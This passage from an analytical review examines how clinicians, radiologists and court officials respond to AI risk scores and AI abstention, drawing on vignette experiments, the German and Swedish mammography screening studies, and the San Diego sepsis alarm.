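Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption in a vignette study of 259 American clinicians, about 95% of whom worked in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. For each case, clinicians therefore had to make three diagnoses and decide whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full records to determine the right answers.

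The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and 50 or more meant the condition was likely. Every clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, they replaced 28 of the 135 scores with the message "the model defers to you". Only about one in ten of those scores was right. Before going on, the clinicians in this group had to confirm that the AI might or might not have rated the condition as likely, and that they should make their own assessment.

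The table covers only the conditions with those 28 scores. The diagnosis figures come from the 2025 version of the study and the treatment figures from a later revision, which lowered the estimates of treatment accuracy by two or three points.

| | No AI | Scores shown (mostly wrong) | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
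| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and hiding the scores restored eight of them. By that figure alone, the assumption behind the simulations looks nearly right.

Hiding the scores removed all of the extra false alarms but none of the extra misses. When the AI abstained, clinicians omitted 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI, a statistically significant increase. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant, so *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) slightly overstates the findings by citing the study as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses as well as more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note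 that in acute respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have.

For diagnoses, misses rose by 7 points while false alarms fell by 6. This is consistent with clinicians becoming more likely to answer "no" without getting worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Treatment decisions look worse because omissions rose by 11 points and unneeded treatments did not fall.

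There are two reasons to treat the rise in omitted treatments with some caution. The researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome in advance, and it fell by only 2 points when the AI abstained. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the session could have contributed to the omissions, which were about equally common in both groups. However, clinicians omitted no more treatments than before for the conditions whose scores stayed on the screen, though accurate scores may have compensated for any tiredness.

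Abstention also looks better when we include those other conditions. Diagnostic accuracy for them was 80% without AI, 85% among clinicians who saw every score and 86% among those for whom the AI sometimes abstained. Weighted by the number of scores of each kind, overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every score and 81% with abstention. A hospital that cared only about the number of correct diagnoses would choose abstention, but one worried mainly about untreated patients would first want to know how to prevent the omissions.

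### Why would a missing score lead to missed conditions?

When the AI declined to answer, clinicians may have taken its message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message did not mean this. The fall in wrongly diagnosed conditions fits this explanation.

When an AI abstains because its confidence is low, a doctor who treats the missing result as mild reassurance will often be adjusting her estimate in the wrong direction. In the pneumothorax example, confidence below 80% means that the probability of a pneumothorax is between 20% and 80%. If 8% of all patients have one, every patient for whom the AI declines to answer is at well above average risk, so the doctor should, if anything, raise her estimate.

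Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians' attention was drawn to the remaining scores. People tend to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, a doctor may settle on pneumonia, which already explains the breathlessness, and not look for a second cause. This could happen only when the AI answers some questions about a patient and not others.

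The clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 when they saw every score. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why they erred towards doing too little, because someone who finds a case hard could just as well give antibiotics to be safe.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but another experiment could, by showing fewer scores without the message. If clinicians still missed as many of the hidden conditions, the message could not be the main cause. If they missed fewer, a clearer message, such as "heart failure not ruled out", would be worth testing.

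### Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Sixty-six of the participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but train for less time than physicians. Wrong scores lowered their treatment accuracy by 18 points, and hiding the scores restored 13. The 191 physicians lost 10 points and regained only 2. When the AI abstained, both groups omitted more of the needed treatments than they had without AI (10 points more for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 11 for the physicians). Longer training seems to have protected somewhat against wrong advice but not against the effect of abstention. These comparisons are exploratory, and the groups were too small to test the differences properly.

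Familiarity with such software may matter more. When the AI abstained, omitted treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work. Among the 78 who had, omitted treatments rose by 2 points, and treatment accuracy returned fully to its level without AI. The experienced users were older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, but being a physician is unlikely to explain the difference, because physicians as a whole omitted as many extra treatments as the other clinicians. The experienced users may have learned how to interpret a missing result, in which case the problem would shrink in hospitals where staff see abstentions every day. But the researchers did not assign anyone to gain experience, so people who choose to use these tools may differ in other ways from those who don't.

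### The researchers knew which scores were wrong

Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to hide by comparing them with the correct diagnoses, so that they could study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain. A real product has to rely on its own estimate of its reliability instead. *OmniMed-Jev* cites two studies from 2026 which found that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

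The scores that a real system hides will therefore be right much more often than one time in ten, and hiding a right answer deprives the doctor of help. For a yes-or-no question, a calibrated system is right at least half the time even when it is least confident, because otherwise it would give the opposite answer.

Showing scores that were mostly wrong lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, showing scores that were mostly right raised it by 5, and hiding scores lowered it by 2. As a rough estimate, if half of the doubtful scores were right, showing them all would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points, slightly more than hiding them would. If 60% were right, as in the pneumothorax example, showing them would lower it by about 1 point and would be the better choice. These estimates assume that a right score helps as much in a hard case as in an easy one, which the study did not test. But they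 suggest that the benefit of abstention in this experiment depended heavily on the researchers' knowledge of the answers.

### Photographs from the Serengeti

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with members of the public, found that a deferral message improved participants' accuracy. The photos came from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which often go off when no animal is there. An AI system judged whether each photo contained an animal and deferred on about 1% of them. It was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so its confidence was a useful guide to when it might be wrong.

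The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 of the deferred photos, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photos with each of four kinds of message. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the study's reported averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

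Telling people that the AI had deferred, without revealing its prediction, raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message to mean the photo was difficult, and so looked more carefully.

Adding the prediction made people less accurate. When they saw the prediction without the deferral message, a wrong one lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by 5.1, close to the effects of wrong and right scores on the clinicians. The reason seems to be that the photos the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Without a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photos the AI had judged correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Correct predictions therefore often confirmed what participants already thought, while wrong ones came on photos where they were guessing.

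The task may explain why these results differ from the clinicians'. Each photo posed a single question, so when the AI deferred and hid its prediction, there were no other answers on the screen to distract people. Someone who suspects that a photo is difficult also has an obvious way to do better, which is to search it again for a distant animal. The clinicians had to consider three conditions, and the AI gave them answers for only some. Bondi and colleagues also measured accuracy, which was not where the clinicians' problem showed up most clearly.

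Bondi and colleagues also gave the test to two experts who work with the Serengeti photos. Both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but otherwise responded somewhat differently from the public. The researchers doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, ways of using AI or levels of expertise.

### Does abstention make people readier to take the remaining advice?

Abstention could also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 455 online participants, who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was always sound. For about half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions.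 The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest switched to the AI's recommendation in 53% of their answers on those last two decisions if it had abstained earlier, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, the share was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to weigh advice against their own opinion every time, and that an occasional break keeps them receptive.

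These were confident laypeople, not professionals. The comparison also has a weakness, because when one group got no advice, the AI told the other to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Confident people may have become less receptive because the AI pushed them to abandon a sound choice, not because it advised every time. The AI also abstained at random, so its silence did not indicate which decisions were difficult.

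Jabbour and colleagues found no comparable effect. When clinicians could see the AI's score for a condition, they diagnosed it with almost the same accuracy whether or not the AI had abstained on other conditions.

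## What has happened where hospitals use such displays every day?

The experiments on abstention used past cases. Some hospitals already use an AI system's score to decide what staff see about a current patient, or how many of them look at the case. Researchers have published results from three large deployments. Two are in breast cancer screening, in Germany and Sweden. The third is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two emergency departments in San Diego.

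| | Low score | Score in between | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | "Normal" tag in the worklist | Nothing | Alert, if the radiologist has found nothing suspicious |
| Sweden | Score of 1 to 7, one reader | Score of 8 or 9 and marks on the image, one reader | Score of 10 and marks on the image, two readers |
| San Diego | Nothing | Nothing | Alert to the nurse, with reasons |

Results improved in all three places. But each place introduced the AI, the display and a new way of working at the same time, so the display may account for little of the improvement.

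### Germany: an alert after the radiologist has decided

German breast cancer screening covers women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the women's mammograms, using either their ordinary software or a viewer with AI from the German company Vara, as they chose.

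Vara's system uses one model tuned to miss very few cancers and another tuned to raise few false alarms. The first tags nearly 60% of examinations as "normal", and radiologists see this tag in the worklist before they open the images. The second identifies the most suspicious 1.5%, but the system alerts the radiologist only if she has judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert, which the company calls a safety net, outlines the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The system shows no prediction for all other examinations.

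At least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The AI scored 3,959 of their examinations high enough for an alert, but the alert appeared in only 2,233 because it stays off when the radiologist has already found something suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156 (52%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

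Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same examinations without help. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right. The researchers plan to check whether any of the women whose alerts were rejected are diagnosed in the two to three years after screening.

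Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the "normal" tag, 30 seconds on those with no prediction and 99 seconds on those that scored high enough for an alert. These differences don't establish that the tag saves time, because clear images are quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not measure reading times in the ordinary software.

### Did the "normal" tag make radiologists less careful?

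The AI also scored the examinations that both radiologists read in their ordinary software, so examinations it classified as normal can be compared by whether the radiologists used the AI viewer. The rates below are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Per 100,000 examinations the AI classed as normal | AI viewer used | Ordinary software only |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a conference | 5,186 | 5,089 |
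| Women recalled | 1,230 | 1,084 |
| Biopsies | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 13 | 23 |

These figures show no reduction in needless recalls, although Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag might reduce them by exploiting automation bias. Radiologists who used the AI viewer did find fewer cancers in this group. They found 20, but would have found about 36 at the rate in the other column. One would expect this if some of them looked less carefully at images already marked "normal".

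The evidence for that is weak, though. The gap in cancers is only just larger than chance would easily produce, and the figures are not adjusted for differences between the radiologists who used the AI viewer and those who did not. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find far more.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and the "normal" tag sometimes influenced the choice. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and because annotations made in different software did not display well together at conferences. As a result, the AI classed 59.4% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's, so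 the AI group had fewer cancers to find.

The researchers discovered this while they were still collecting data and switched to a method called overlap weighting. It weights each examination by the chance that another one, read by the same radiologists and given the same AI verdict (normal or not normal), would have ended up in the other group.

Suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations and 30 of 100 others. The 90 tagged examinations in the AI group get a weight of 0.1 each and the 10 in the control group get 0.9 each, so the weighted total is 9 in both groups. For the other examinations, the 30 in the AI group get 0.7 each and the 70 in the control group get 0.3 each, so the total is 21 in both groups. Tagged examinations therefore make up 30% of each group after weighting. Radiologists who always or never use the AI viewer get a weight of zero because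 they offer no comparison.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers both before and after adjustment. The adjusted increase was 17.6%, with a plausible range from 5.7% to 30.8%. Adjustment made a much bigger difference to recalls, turning a 16% increase into a 2.5% decrease. The AI group's surplus of easy examinations can't explain that reversal, because it would have made the group's unadjusted recall rate look too low. Most of the change must therefore come from adjusting for which radiologists read the images. Those who recall many women seem to have used the AI viewer more.

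In one of several tests of the method, the researchers applied it to an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and they found a difference of only 0.8%. But the method balances the groups only on whether the AI classed an examination as normal, so the remaining examinations may have differed between the groups. Among these, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough for an alert. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more obvious cancers, unless this difference also resulted from who read the images. The control group was not entirely free of AI influence either, because a radiologist who switched software after reading the tagged examinations knew that the AI had not classed the others as normal.

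Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily help more women. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Some of these early cancers would never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Sweden: a score from the start

A Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided the problem of choice by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and reports results for the first 80,033 women. Sixteen radiologists read the images, and before each session they rolled a die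 to decide which group's images to read.

Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists saw the score in the worklist and beside the images, so they knew it before they formed an opinion. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also circle suspicious areas, each with a score from 1 to 98. Radiologists were supposed to reveal these marks only after reading the images unaided.

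The scores are ranks, and the manufacturer set them so that each would cover roughly a tenth of examinations. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the most suspicious, not that it probably shows cancer. The top category, 10H, covers roughly the highest 1% of examinations.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Share with cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% |
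| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 10, except 10H | 2,385 | 72 | 3% |
| 10H | 490 | 136 | 28% |

The ranking was very informative, since examinations scored 10H contained more than half of all the cancers found. But a radiologist would have to know the percentages behind the scores to use them well. The steps on the scale look equal, but risk rises sharply from 7 to 8 and from 9 to 10H and changes little between 1 and 7.

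Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This reasoning is sound if radiologists treat the score as a base rate for the examination in front of them, but the approach risks the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found.

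The radiologists used their own judgment alongside the system's scores. They were told to recall every woman with a 10H score unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but over the whole trial they recalled only 38.9% of these women, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the first analysis, 72% of the 10H women they recalled had cancer, so they were good at choosing whom to recall. Judging their decisions not to recall would require knowing how many of the remaining 10H women also had cancer.

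### More cancers found, and about as many missed

AI-supported screening found more cancers with far less work and almost the same number of false alarms.

| | AI-supported | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

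The last row comes from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them.

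Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but researchers can count only known cancers, so sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more, even if some of the extra ones are harmless. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the rest were presumably cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. The results of the next round should help distinguish the two.

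Some signs are encouraging. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

### Do radiologists learn to use the score?

The Swedish radiologists worked with the scores for about 20 months and found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. Few participants in experiments get this much practice and feedback. Radiologists using AI found 20% more cancers in the first analysis and 29% more in the analysis of the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the system and perhaps trusted it more. But the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the radiologists improved between the two analyses, with plausible ranges of about 0% to 50% and 9% to 51%.

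The feedback was also one-sided, because radiologists who cleared a woman with cancer would find out only if the cancer came to light later, perhaps after a year or more. Software updates can also make what radiologists have learned out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share with a lower score therefore fell from 12.9% to 6.5%, which makes a score below 10 more reassuring than it used to be. In Germany, Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. A hospital could help by showing the current cancer rate for each score beside the score.

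### San Diego: silence when the patient is unfamiliar

COMPOSER, the sepsis alarm, is a rare example of a system in daily use that can abstain because a patient's data look unfamiliar. Every hour it takes in test results, vital signs and other records, and uses a form of conformal prediction to compare them with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. It then estimates the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, unless the data are too unlike these examples, perhaps because tests are missing or someone has entered a wrong value. It labels those cases "indeterminate" instead.

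*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the COMPOSER algorithm on the records of 515,720 patients. COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the time windows as indeterminate for patients without sepsis, and 8% for patients with it. In emergency departments, where it was later used in San Diego, the shares were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%. COMPOSER gave less than a quarter as many false alarms as an ordinary neural network. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had an indeterminate result throughout the period when an alarm would have been useful.

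The nurses in San Diego apparently received no message about indeterminate cases, so an indeterminate patient would have looked the same to them as one with a low score. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe an alert that appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above a cut-off. It gives the main reasons for the score and asks for a response, such as "will notify MD immediately". They describe no alert for indeterminate patients.

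Showing no message avoids the risk that staff will misread one, as the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues may have done, but staff can also misread the absence of a message. Shashikumar and colleagues warned that a low score based on missing data could create false confidence, and a missing alert could do the same. They were unsure how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. One of their ideas was to distinguish several kinds of indeterminate case and attach a recommendation to each, such as ordering more laboratory tests.

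In emergency departments, COMPOSER returned an indeterminate result about half as often in time windows with sepsis as in those without, so an indeterminate result should make a doctor slightly less worried. When a system instead abstains because a case is close to the borderline, the patient's risk is often well above average. A useful message would have to explain why the system abstained.

### Fewer deaths than expected

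In the five months after the alarm went live in December 2022, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, or 22 more people. Staff completed the recommended set of early treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

The study had no simultaneous control group, so its result depends on a forecast death rate of 11.4%. The death rate was 10.3% in the two years before the alarm, and the observed fall from that rate was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical model that predicted a rise in deaths. That rise is plausible because the months after the launch were mostly winter and the model allowed for the season, COVID-19 and how ill patients were. But an error in the forecast could easily have created or hidden much of the effect.

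The alarm may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. Patients met the definition only if doctors ordered a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert could prompt doctors to order these for milder cases. The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the additional patients were less ill, the death rate would fall even without better treatment. The patients' average severity scores did not change, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

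Deaths fell clearly at one of the two hospitals, which serves many poorer patients, but did not change significantly at the other, a specialist centre. Nurses said they would notify a doctor at once in response to about 55% of the alerts, and these patients received antibiotics sooner. The alarm could plausibly save lives this way, but nurses probably also called a doctor fastest for the patients who looked sickest. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics, even though only about one alert in five was correct in earlier tests.

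San Diego's hospitals also spent six months preparing, surveyed and trained the nurses, and gave them frequent feedback. All of this could have made staff more alert to sepsis, whatever the screen showed. The abstentions probably helped by sparing nurses false alarms, and nurses saw fewer than two alerts each per month, but there was no version without abstentions for comparison.

### A trial of the display itself

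MASAI comes closest to measuring the effect of a display because it was randomised, but screening in the AI group differed in four ways at once: radiologists saw a score, could reveal marks on the image, were instructed to recall the highest-risk cases, and usually worked without a second reader. The trial shows that this combination works, and a hospital that adopts all of it can expect similar benefits if its radiologists and patients are similar.

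Comparisons with other trials don't settle which part matters. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's results when they first read the images. The system sent high-scoring examinations to a conference even if no radiologist had selected them, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues think letting radiologists see the scores and marks could be part of the reason, but they note that the two studies used different software. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average for these two trials and a Korean one, but advises against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

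An analysis now under way could narrow this down. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the AI on the control group's images, to see whether radiologists in the AI group raised fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and missed fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The high-risk comparison will be more informative, because two radiologists read those examinations in both groups, so any difference would have to come from the score, the marks or the instruction to recall. Only one radiologist read the low-risk examinations in the AI group, compared with two in the control group, and that alone could explain fewer false alarms.

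To isolate the effect of showing the score, researchers would have to show or hide it at random while using the same AI and the same rules for single and double reading in both groups. In a system like MASAI's, they would also have to change the worklists. MASAI had separate lists for single and double reading, so radiologists could tell from the list whether an examination had scored 10, even with the number hidden. The first radiologist would have to read from a mixed list, and the software would assign a second radiologist afterwards when the rules required one. Similar trials could show or hide the German system's "normal" tag at random while keeping the alerts.

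By a standard calculation, such a trial would need about 160,000 women to detect a rise in recalls from 2.0% to 2.2%, and more to detect a similar relative change in cancers found. National screening programmes are large enough, and random assignment can fit easily into routine work, as it did when the Swedish radiologists used dice. In San Diego, researchers could randomly show nurses either no message or one such as "too little data to assess sepsis risk" for indeterminate patients. They could then measure whether staff ordered the missing tests, which would require far fewer patients than measuring deaths.

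## How do judges and lawyers respond to risk scores and uncertain AI advice?

Most of the risk scores that judges see come from tools much simpler than the AI systems in hospitals. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* reproduces one example, a checklist that Kentucky used between 2011 and 2013. Court staff answered questions about the defendant and added up the points for each "yes". A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Such scores usually represent the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested.

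In the United States, a judge or magistrate typically sees a defendant's risk score at the first hearing after an arrest. This hearing lasts one to five minutes, according to Policy Research's *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (2023). The judge can release the defendant without conditions, release him with conditions such as bail money or electronic monitoring, or keep him in jail until trial.

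It is hard to tell which of these decisions is correct. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. If she releases him and the police arrest him again, she may still have been right, because a 20% risk of rearrest means that four out of five such people are not rearrested. He has not yet been convicted, and he can lose his job or home while in jail. *Justice at Risk?* describes the task as balancing public safety against the person's legal and human rights. How much risk justifies detention depends on law and values, so a score can't settle it. Most experiments with court professionals therefore measure whether a display changed their decisions, not whether it improved them.

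### Does the format of a score matter?

Three vignette studies with court professionals found that the format of risk information had almost no effect, though earlier research gave good reason to expect one. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which people saw more danger in "1 in 10" than in "10%". It also cites a study in which people were more willing to confine someone described as 26% likely to be violent than someone described as 74% likely to be non-violent.

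Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested whether the way a defendant's risk is worded affects release recommendations. Their 246 participants included judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial services staff, who gather information about defendants for the court. Each read one paragraph about a man accused of stealing from a pawn shop. The researchers randomly varied whether his risk appeared as a percentage or a frequency, and whether it was described as his chance of success (returning to court and staying out of trouble) or of failure. Neither variation made an overall difference to whether participants recommended release with or without conditions.

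Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested ranges on 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Some saw a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range from 30% to 50%. Seeing a range instead of a single number did not affect their release decisions either. That is arguably the right response for people who would otherwise have seen 40%, the middle of the range, because a range is mainly a reason to look for more information, and a judge with a few minutes per case has little chance to do that. Comparing people who saw 30% with people who saw 50% would better test whether they used the number.

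Ruback and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of detail. They recruited 200 practitioners in four Pennsylvania counties. Most were probation officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and only 24 were judges. Each read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested within three years of release. They then saw a risk score from 0 to 14, estimated the chance again and chose a sentence.

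One group saw only the total score. A second group also saw the points for each factor that raised the score, and a third saw the points for all eight factors, including those that added nothing. Within each group, some participants saw the rearrest rate for every score in a bar graph, and others saw it in a table.

The amount of detail had no significant effect on the estimates. The choice between graph and table mattered only for the two burglaries. Estimates were about 3 percentage points higher with the graph than with the table for one burglary, and 3 points lower for the other. Even this small effect is doubtful, because the published averages combine estimates made before and after the display, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone saw a graph or a table.

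The score itself did change what people thought, though not by much.

| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before seeing the score | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

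Practitioners changed their estimate 45% of the time. Their first estimates were above the statistical rate in all six cases, by almost 15 points on average. Seeing the score closed less than a quarter of that gap. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues adjusted their assessments towards the AI's by a similarly small amount.

Ruback and colleagues suggest that practitioners may have thought the score added nothing, since the summaries already contained the facts used to calculate it. This is partly reasonable, because treating the score as wholly new evidence would count those facts twice. But practitioners can't tell from the facts alone how often people with such a record are rearrested, and they seem to have overestimated that rate. They may still have been right to estimate above the statistical rate, because all six offenders had gone to state prison and so may have been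 riskier than others with the same score. The researchers compared the estimates with the rates for each score, not with what the six people did later.

Practitioners ranked full detail with a graph first and the bare score with a table last, but these preferences were a poor guide to what affected them. A court could still have a good reason to show the detail, since a defence lawyer who can see the points can object if one is wrong.

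### Indifferent officials or weak tests?

These results rule out very large effects of format but not moderate ones. By a rough calculation, a study that splits 246 people into two equal groups can reliably detect a difference in recommendations only if it is at least about 18 percentage points. With 298 people, the minimum is about 16 points, assuming that half saw the range and each person made one yes-or-no decision. If a display led judges to detain five more defendants in every hundred, it would matter a great deal to a court system, but neither study would have been likely to detect the effect.

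The Pennsylvania study was more sensitive because it recorded estimates instead of yes-or-no choices. Its standard errors suggest it would probably have detected a difference of about 7 points between graph and table in a given case. Ruback and colleagues still say low statistical power may explain why the amount of detail made no difference.

Court professionals do take the content of a score into account. In the pawn shop experiment, they chose release with conditions more often when the risk was high than when it was low. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), 340 judges sentenced a defendant in a written case, with or without risk information. The information made them less likely to lock up a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to lock up a relatively poor one. The researchers suggest that judges without the information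 saw poverty as a reason to blame the defendant less, while judges thinking about risk saw it as a sign of danger.

A better explanation for the lack of format effects may be that officials disagree about what a given number means. Rodriguez and colleagues found that officials either interpreted the risk value subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk. If one official considers 30% high and another considers 50% acceptable, their disagreement will hide any effect of showing "30% to 50%" instead of "40%". Researchers could address this with a crossover study in which each official decides many cases in both formats.

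### What "low risk" means to different officials

Categories such as "low" and "high" leave even more room for interpretation. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (2023), McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues gave 309 people who work in American juvenile courts a case about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. About 79% of the participants were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. The researchers randomly varied whether the case described Michael as low, moderate, high or very high risk, and as Black or White, and kept everything else the same.

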